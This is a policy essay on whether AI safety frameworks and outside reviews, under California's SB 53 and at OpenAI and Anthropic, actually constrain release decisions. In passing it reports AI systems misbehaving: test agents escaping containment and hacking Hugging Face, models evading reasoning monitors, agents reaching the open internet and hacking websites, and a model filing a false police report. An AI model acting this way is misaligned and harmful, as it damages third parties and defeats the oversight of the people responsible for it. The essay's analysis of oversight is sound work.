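SB 53 makes it easier for a required procedure to become paperwork, because a developer writes its own rules and is the first to interpret them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disagreed, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also operate independently for long periods, which the company believed this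 model could not do.

Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI may still have been right about what its drafters meant. But if a company publishes its interpretation on the same day as the model that benefits from it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is clarifying its policy or amending it.

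The same article describes a similar case at Google, which had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. That answer makes the commitment depend on the underlying model, but the commitment's wording refers to the update's capabilities and performance. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

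Lawyers in any company have to interpret vague rules, so an interpretation isn't suspicious in itself. An observer inside the company could check when people wrote it down. An interpretation recorded months before the test results came in, when nobody knew which model it would help, deserves much more trust than one written afterward.

There is also evidence that structures adopted partly for appearances can have real effects. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly analyzed data on 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers' performance on diversity did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest gains followed measures that made somebody responsible, such as appointing a diversity officer or committee. The workplaces chose these measures themselves,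 so some of the gains may reflect employers who already cared about diversity. Still, the result is a reason to ask whether an AI company's evaluation team has a named person whose job gets harder when the team is ignored.

### Auditing the system instead of the result

Michael Power, an accounting professor, described a third mechanism in *The Audit Society* (1997), drawing mostly on Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often can't inspect an organisation's work directly because there is too much of it or it is too technical, so they check that the organisation has a system for controlling it. Managers respond by making that system easy to audit, keeping more written records and using more measures that are easy to document. The public then treats a report that the system exists as assurance that the work is good. After a failure, people usually ask for more auditing, even if no audit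 of that kind could have found the problem.

Anthropic openly limits its yearly check to procedural compliance. Researchers at a company preparing for such a check might choose a standard test with a clean log over an open-ended search for strange behaviour, because an auditor can easily confirm that 500 questions were answered. A skilled person's week of failed attempts to make a model misbehave is much harder to document, though it may be better evidence.

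Power's criticism is easy to overstate. His book argues from cases and doesn't measure how often audits become empty formalities. Checking whether somebody completed each step also takes little effort, and it catches omissions that experts might overlook while arguing about the substance. The main AI dispute of 2026 concerns an alleged omission of this kind.

### Planning requirements that worked

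In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer give the best-known defence of making companies plan for themselves. They distinguish rules by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. A regulator can tell a factory which filter to install, limit what comes out of the chimney, or make the factory study its own processes and write a plan for reducing the danger. They argue that the last approach suits industries where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technology to fit them all. Food safety is one of their examples, because contamination can enter at different points in each plant and inspectors can't test every meal.

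Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. It meets the first only partly, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models.

Coglianese and Lazer also recognise that a company may not plan well if its interests differ from the public's, so the government needs some ability to judge the plans. This is difficult for AI because the lack of measurable results that makes planning rules attractive also makes a bad plan hard to detect.

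Lori Bennear measured the effects of such rules in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Fourteen US states had required manufacturing plants to write plans for preventing pollution. Using data on about 31,000 plants across the country, Bennear compared changes in reported toxic releases at plants covered by these laws with changes at plants that weren't. The covered plants cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more. They were also more likely to adopt measures that reduced pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its requirement and then faded.

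This is a large effect for a planning rule, especially since states such as Massachusetts required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. The simplest explanation is that planning made managers notice waste. If a plant is leaking solvent it has paid for, finding the leak can save money. The effect may have faded because managers found the cheapest improvements in their early plans and had only expensive ones left.

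The estimate has weaknesses. States chose whether to pass these laws, so the states with planning rules may have differed in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could reflect plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold. Some of those plants did use less of the chemical, but their remaining pollution was no longer counted.

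I would expect less from planning rules for AI.

A pollution plan often pays for itself, whereas a test that finds a dangerous ability usually costs the developer money. The states could also check whether the rule was working by adding up the pounds of chemicals reported each year. There is no comparable measure for catastrophic risk, so if the benefits of AI planning also faded after a few years, regulators might not notice.

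### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for managing the most serious risks in its own way, including where its practices go beyond the law.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because the laws use their own definitions and compute thresholds. But with this split, its legal promises are now mainly in a document it wrote to explain how it meets its legal duties, so it might be able to break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53.

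The new framework covers four categories of risk, and uses tiers from one to three to describe how dangerous a model's abilities are.

| Category | Tiers | How settled they are |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | OpenAI calls them measurable thresholds for making decisions |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Mainly biological and chemical; research on the rest continues |
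| Harmful manipulation | None | OpenAI calls its approach exploratory |
| Loss of control | Three | Exploratory, except for AI self-improvement |

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the other evaluations couldn't fill the gap. (The April 2025 version did track AI self-improvement, which covers part of the risk.)

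OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The text of the framework supports each side on some points. OpenAI never promised a tier for manipulation. It wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and would publish "details" of its assessments when it launched a model, which isn't quite a promise to publish the tiers. Forlini reported that each tier came with its own mitigations, but the framework lists none. It commits OpenAI to safeguards suited to the model's abilities and to holding a model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but doesn't define acceptable risk.

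However, OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for the three releases, someone must have worked out which tiers applied. SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, and a tier would seem to count as a result. The statute therefore gives the Midas Project a better argument than the framework's looser wording does. The claim is still one watchdog's allegation, and no regulator's finding or court ruling supports it.

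Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, shows what the missing tier would have added. In it, OpenAI disclosed that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to do so, and perhaps mostly on tasks that needed little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Under the governance framework, a model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade several detection methods, including this kind of monitoring. Readers of the card have some of the relevant evidence but can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached that tier, or why.

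OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately and left them out of its public reports, in which case the failure is one of disclosure. Or it may never have assigned them, in which case it published a decision process that it didn't use. Internal records dated before each release would show which is true.

The second possibility would look a lot like decoupling, but OpenAI could still have done serious safety work. The company classified Astra as "critical" for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing and a comparatively broad risk assessment. The Preparedness Framework thus seems to have changed a decision about Astra, while the document written for regulators had no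 visible effect on it.

Some of the framework's change rules also suggest it was built for compliance. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates and decide which are required, although safety staff can propose them. Material changes go to board committees "for oversight", with no stated need for their approval. A more promising clause requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. This record could be quite useful if staff write it before a release and return to it afterwards.

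The safety reviews that OpenAI announced in November may leave a clearer record of future decisions, but they don't show whether anyone assigned tiers to the three earlier models.

### The incident outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

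The reason is the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which normally leaves out a break-in to another company's computers. The agents' behaviour arguably fell under the clause on models that deceive their developers, but the state evidently disagreed. The duty to publish a report on a new model didn't apply either, because it takes effect when a developer deploys a model and these were still in testing.

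The first state law of its kind failed to cover a prominent loss of control within seven months of taking effect. It failed because the threshold that triggered its procedures was in the wrong place, not because the procedures had become obsolete, and only the Legislature could move the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called the narrower approach a mistake.

OpenAI itself revealed the incident, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes proposed amendments that would extend the law to models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

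The proposal would fix the particular gap, but its definition of a serious incident is modelled on the last accident and could miss the next one, as SB 53's definition did. It covers only conduct capable of bypassing a third party's security and compromising its confidential information. In a separate lawsuit, advocacy groups describe an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The definition would probably exclude that incident, because a false report needn't breach any security or expose a secret. It would probably also exclude an incident confined to the developer's own systems, even though such an incident might be the best early warning.

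OpenAI's request may also serve its commercial interests. Fortune noted that OpenAI's new safeguards needed a lot of engineering and computing, which smaller competitors may find harder to afford. A company can benefit from a good rule, so this isn't a reason to reject the amendments, but legislators should probably not let OpenAI write the definition. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October and called for a broader set of safeguards.

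### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The suit is not a direct action to enforce SB 53, but the omission doesn't by itself rule out an argument based on it, because the unfair competition law allows plaintiffs to rely on breaches of other statutes. The Midas Project's complaint about missing tiers is separate.

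The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control while failing to follow its internal policies. If the state proves this last claim, it will have shown decoupling almost as Meyer and Rowan described it.

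No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The best-supported may be that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, because the state says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office. The number alone doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of them. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has cooperated constructively with the office, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

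A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order changing the companies' conduct. The groups can't enforce SB 53's framework duties, so they too turned to the older law. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm. These are also allegations. Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult here.

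Bonta summed up the state's position as a simple rule against building or testing dangerous things without proper safeguards. That is a general substantive standard, much like the one in SB 1047. California's basic provisions on public nuisance date from 1872, so a broad rule about outcomes can last a long time. But a court has to decide what the rule requires of an AI company, and will do so long after the hack. Under SB 53, the state could have learned of such an incident within 15 days if the law's definition had been better.

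### How to tell whether a procedure informs a decision

One sign that a procedure has become paperwork is that people can skip a step without consequence. If a launch needs a risk tier and nobody has assigned one, the launch should stop, or at least somebody senior should have to explain why it went ahead. If it proceeds and an outsider notices the omission months later, the decision probably didn't depend on the tier. OpenAI's unpublished tiers fit this pattern, although private records could show otherwise. Its pause over Astra's cyber abilities is the opposite case, because a classification slowed the company down.

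Before a test begins, an observer with access to the company could also ask the people in charge which result would change their plans. "Above 40, we delay until the filter is ready" is a good answer even if 40 turns out to be the wrong number. If nobody can name such a result, the researchers may still learn something from the test, but it is unlikely to affect the release.

Drafts are better evidence than final reports of whether an analysis informed a decision. When people use a report to decide, early versions tend to contain unresolved disagreements and options that were later rejected, and the decision changes as the analysis does. A report begun after the decision usually argues in one direction from the first page. Dates help distinguish the two and are harder to embellish than prose. A company could backdate a document or invent a disagreement, but that would be deliberate deception,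 which goes well beyond ordinary paper compliance.

A long run of approvals is weaker evidence than it seems that a review has become paperwork. Suppose a sound review would stop each release with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. The chance of ten approvals in a row is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so an outsider could learn very little from them. After 30 releases the chance falls to about 4 percent, and suspicion would be reasonable, but a developer that releases a model every two months would take five years to reach that number. Even then, the review might be sound, because engineers might have fixed the problems before it took place.

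## Does outside review change a developer's conclusions?

Outside reviewers have found errors in Anthropic's risk reports and have told the public things the company left out. There is much less evidence that they have changed the company's conclusions. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the best case to examine. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. On November 5, the evaluator METR published an estimate less favorable to that conclusion, and on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the change, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it.

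### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic can meet the threshold with models that could replace its whole research staff or, as in this case, with a doubling of the rate of AI progress. It must observe or expect a doubling relative to both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than things like extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

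The word "expects" lets Anthropic act before benchmark scores are available. Zinner points out that by the time scores show faster progress, the research that produced it has already been done.

Doubling the rate of progress is usually much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, or about 1.85 times the original speed. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Researchers may also try their best ideas first, in which case the extra experiments are worth less than the early ones.

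Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal polls in October on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about twelvefold. METR considered this very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### The May review

METR first reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably.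 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's more basic objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the research itself. Anthropic had missed this possibility in its argument.

From the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 came out, including from METR's own tests. A reader who saw only that METR and Anthropic agreed would therefore have overestimated the strength of Anthropic's argument.

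METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. In that second version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public one.

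These planned amendments are the clearest sign that reviewers affect what Anthropic writes. Weak reasoning is harder to fix than a specific mistake such as a miscounted answer, and the May amendments evidently didn't fix it. METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating, and Anthropic kept it, so the review couldn't show whether Anthropic would change a conclusion that its reviewer rejected.

METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, measures that change early enough to give warning. Anthropic discussed them in its August report. It may have been following METR's advice, but it also needed such measures to apply its own threshold.

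### August: a public estimate and a private one

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering its models up to July 15. Anthropic said that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating because its best tests had saturated.

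The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been accurate at 1.3, so readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its threshold. METR judged that the public text understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

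METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. So the two organisations disagreed much more about how to describe a number very close to the threshold than about how dangerous the models were.

How much a new model appears to have improved can depend on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's report, Mowshowitz compared "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, with the earlier Mythos 5. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, or about a month of progress. The gap was much bigger on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent.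 Mowshowitz guessed that the index underrated Model 2 because Anthropic had built it for internal work and hadn't trained it in a wide range of general skills. If so, an index of general ability could be slow to register the change that the threshold is meant to catch.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This was a large effort for an outside review, about half a year of one person's work, though very small compared with the research it was assessing.

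Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR doesn't seem to need the company's money, since it reported on its *Updates* page in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does need Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. A reviewer that wants to return next year has some reason to be tactful, though METR's published criticisms suggest it didn't hold back much.

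The terms of outside review improved during the autumn. In September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, based partly on ten working days of testing. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR wasn't checking whether the model had crossed any particular threshold. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. For the November documents, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could say where Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

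Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace.

For the study of acceleration, METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Its main published estimates were these:

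| What METR estimated | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement for well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

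The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include, which could matter more. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

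METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and considered this figure very uncertain too. The percentage matters because the policy's condition is met only if progress has doubled compared with both the past rate and the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. The new rate would be double the old one but only about 1.67 times the rate without AI, so the condition would not be met. With a new rate of 3, the rate without AI would be 1.4, and progress would be a little more than double that.

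Careful people could therefore accept all of METR's central figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thought it had. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She summarised the rule as a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and by that comparison METR's central estimate is just high enough to cross the threshold.

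### What the redactions hid

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of which important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

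Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for the company's policy, gave the same reason and added that the missing details had commercial value, but admitted that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's findings without them. The argument is serious, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help a less careful company. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence it would have released if safety had been its only concern.

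The right to disclose the redactions proved valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noticed that the public document relies heavily on the benchmark index, although METR relied most on evidence it couldn't show. A reader who didn't know this might have seen the range from 1.1 to 2.9 and dismissed the conclusion as a guess. Readers now know that more evidence exists but can't check it, and METR wrote that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

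Redaction is a particular problem for the most alarming findings. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If other experts had seen the evidence, they might have interpreted it differently, and the public would have learned how much the conclusion depended on who was judging.

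The redactions also make it harder to catch METR's own mistakes. In May, METR found the miscounted survey answer because it could compare Anthropic's summary with the answers. Nobody outside the two organisations can check the redacted parts of METR's November assessment in this way. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought the report was worth having even with them. That seems right, since METR revealed the number 1.97 and the more worried wording in the private report, while the public would otherwise have had only "not yet by a factor of 2".

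METR's review also came late, 83 days after the Risk Report and nearly four months after the date the report covered. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold, Anthropic had already released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic changed its position in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had failed to notice one in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current models as exceeding that threshold.

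METR published its findings between the second version and the third, so the review may appear to have forced the changes in the third. It could have influenced Anthropic even earlier. METR finished its work on October 29, and Anthropic had to read the findings to redact them before publication, so its staff may well have known METR's views when they wrote the November 2 version.

But the same dates fit other explanations. Anthropic's private estimate was already close to two in July, and four more months of fast progress could have taken the company past the threshold even without a reviewer. A company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose anything investors might consider important. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which suggests METR may not have needed to persuade him.

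The two organisations also gave different reasons. METR thought that the models of July 15 might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It didn't say that its August assessment had been wrong. METR's October estimate also concerned the overall rate of progress, so the reasons overlap, but Anthropic could have reached its decision from its own forecasts alone.

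The public record therefore shows the order of events but not what caused the decision. An internal draft from early October that concluded there was no crossing, followed by a revision that cited METR's calculations, would be good evidence that the review mattered. A September forecast of a crossing would be good evidence against this. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Anthropic would have reached the same decision within a few months without METR's review, which made it more awkward to wait.

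Outsiders can't assess the decision itself either. Zinner notes that the evidence Anthropic didn't let METR share included forecasts for future models. The company also didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to stop training, withdraw a model or delay a release only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Otherwise, it requires only the company's own programme of security research, logging, checks and reviewed Risk Reports, and Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for finishing this work. On November 10 the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

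Anthropic gave up little by announcing that it had met the threshold, because most of the work was already under way. In October it had declared one of the goals, on finding ways past its own filters, complete. If crossing the threshold had meant a six-month halt to training, the company would have had far more reason to dispute a figure of 1.97, and with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 it could easily have found grounds to do so. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a reviewer can change a developer's conclusion when the change would have serious consequences for the developer.

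Mowshowitz doubts that an AI company would accept that expense. He expects the company to change or ignore the threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. On this view, a reviewer should spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold and more on whether it is dangerous, because the company will act on the danger. But that gives up the main advantage of a threshold, that the company agrees in advance what it will do.

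### Bad news from Anthropic itself

Some of the most important facts in the August report came from Anthropic itself, not from a reviewer. The company disclosed that its bioweapon filters did not run on some of its traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document, although most coverage led with the higher rating for misalignment.

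The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic hadn't yet noticed it when it published its February Risk Report during that time. According to ai.rud.is, the company later revised its assessment of that weapons risk for the worse. METR's reviews wouldn't have found the problem because they covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research.

Anthropic also reported that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that in one instance unmonitored agents had had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but after these disclosures he wrote that "it turns out I was wrong", because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but wouldn't have expected the company to tell the public about all of them. His praise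 assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst, which he can't check.

The procedure probably deserves some of the credit for the disclosure. Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous Risk Report, and eleven months without filters is clearly noteworthy. The people writing the report therefore had to consider the filters even though no outsider had asked about them. They could still have described the gap in one vague sentence, and hardly anyone outside the company would have known.

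But a company with a duty to report can disclose only what it has noticed. Mowshowitz cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only through a large retrospective review, begun after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their own tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not when Mowshowitz wrote about it. He thought it should at least request one next time.

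Outsiders who test a system may be better at finding problems the company has missed than outsiders who only read a report about it. In March, METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Findings like these are also harder for a developer to dispute than a judgment about whether 1.97 is close enough to a threshold of 2.

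## What makes a fixed procedure constrain decisions?

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic's August report, but it couldn't make the company wait for the review. A procedure constrains a developer only if somebody can delay or stop a decision when a step is missing or its result is bad. Six design choices largely determine whether anybody has that power. Each involves a tradeoff, and a drafter who always chose the strictest option might produce a procedure so slow that developers would have good reasons to abandon it.

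### If someone skips a step

SB 53 imposes no automatic consequences for violations. If a developer releases a model without the required report, the model stays available while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

A drafter can reverse this by making the release wait for the missing step. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a rule for audits that test whether a developer's staff understand research that AI helped carry out. If the audit meeting doesn't happen within the allowed time, any release that depends on the research must wait until it does, so the developer has a reason to hold the meeting promptly. Restrictions also continue while the developer appeals against a bad result.

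The drawback is that a slow or hostile reviewer can block a safe model by doing nothing. A deadline for the reviewer helps, but if a missed deadline means automatic approval, a developer can get its model approved by supplying its documents late. It would be better to bring in a substitute reviewer instead.

A default of "no change without approval" can also keep a threshold that is too lenient in force when the developer wants to tighten it but lacks approval. The default should therefore block only changes that loosen protection.

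### Reasons before or after the change

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would give large developers 30 days after a material change to their framework to publish a justification, as SB 53 does. A company could therefore change what counts as too dangerous before explaining why. The bill is much stricter with the Commerce Department, which would have to explain itself before changing the compute or revenue thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. It would have to propose the change, take public comments, publish a final version and then wait at least 180 days. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

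Publishing in advance lets critics find a mistake while it is still easy to correct. It also takes time, alerts competitors to a coming release, and might reveal which dangerous ability a new model has. A developer could give sensitive details to a regulator or reviewer in confidence, but then the public couldn't scrutinize them.

A company that only has to give notice can publish a poor argument, receive decisive objections and still go ahead on schedule. Thirty days' notice also gives an expert enough time to critique a memo, but rarely enough to run a laboratory study that would refute it.

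### Who picks, pays and informs the reviewer

If four of the five organisations that could review a new threshold would reject it, a developer that can choose its reviewer will be tempted to hire the fifth. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for an agency that would approve them and competition pushed agencies towards leniency.

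Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, nevertheless want developers to choose their own regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic.) In their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but may switch to another. Because a regulator that misses the outcome can lose its licence, Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency instead of leniency.

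Government oversight of private regulators should work best where officials can count the outcomes. In one example, a government tracks accidents involving self-driving cars and checks whether the cars a particular regulator oversees have too many. Nobody can compare regulators by how many AI-assisted pandemics they prevented, so officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. Weil objects that a government with the expertise to do this would have much less need for private regulators. That's partly right, but checking a few regulators' methods should take fewer experts than examining every model.

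Weil would make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to employ honest reviewers. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, in 1894 because they wanted to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires. But Weil concedes that insurance works poorly for extreme catastrophes, which are the main risks that safety frameworks address. The damage would exceed what any insurer could pay, so the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Still, better security and containment would reduce both insurable and uninsurable harms.

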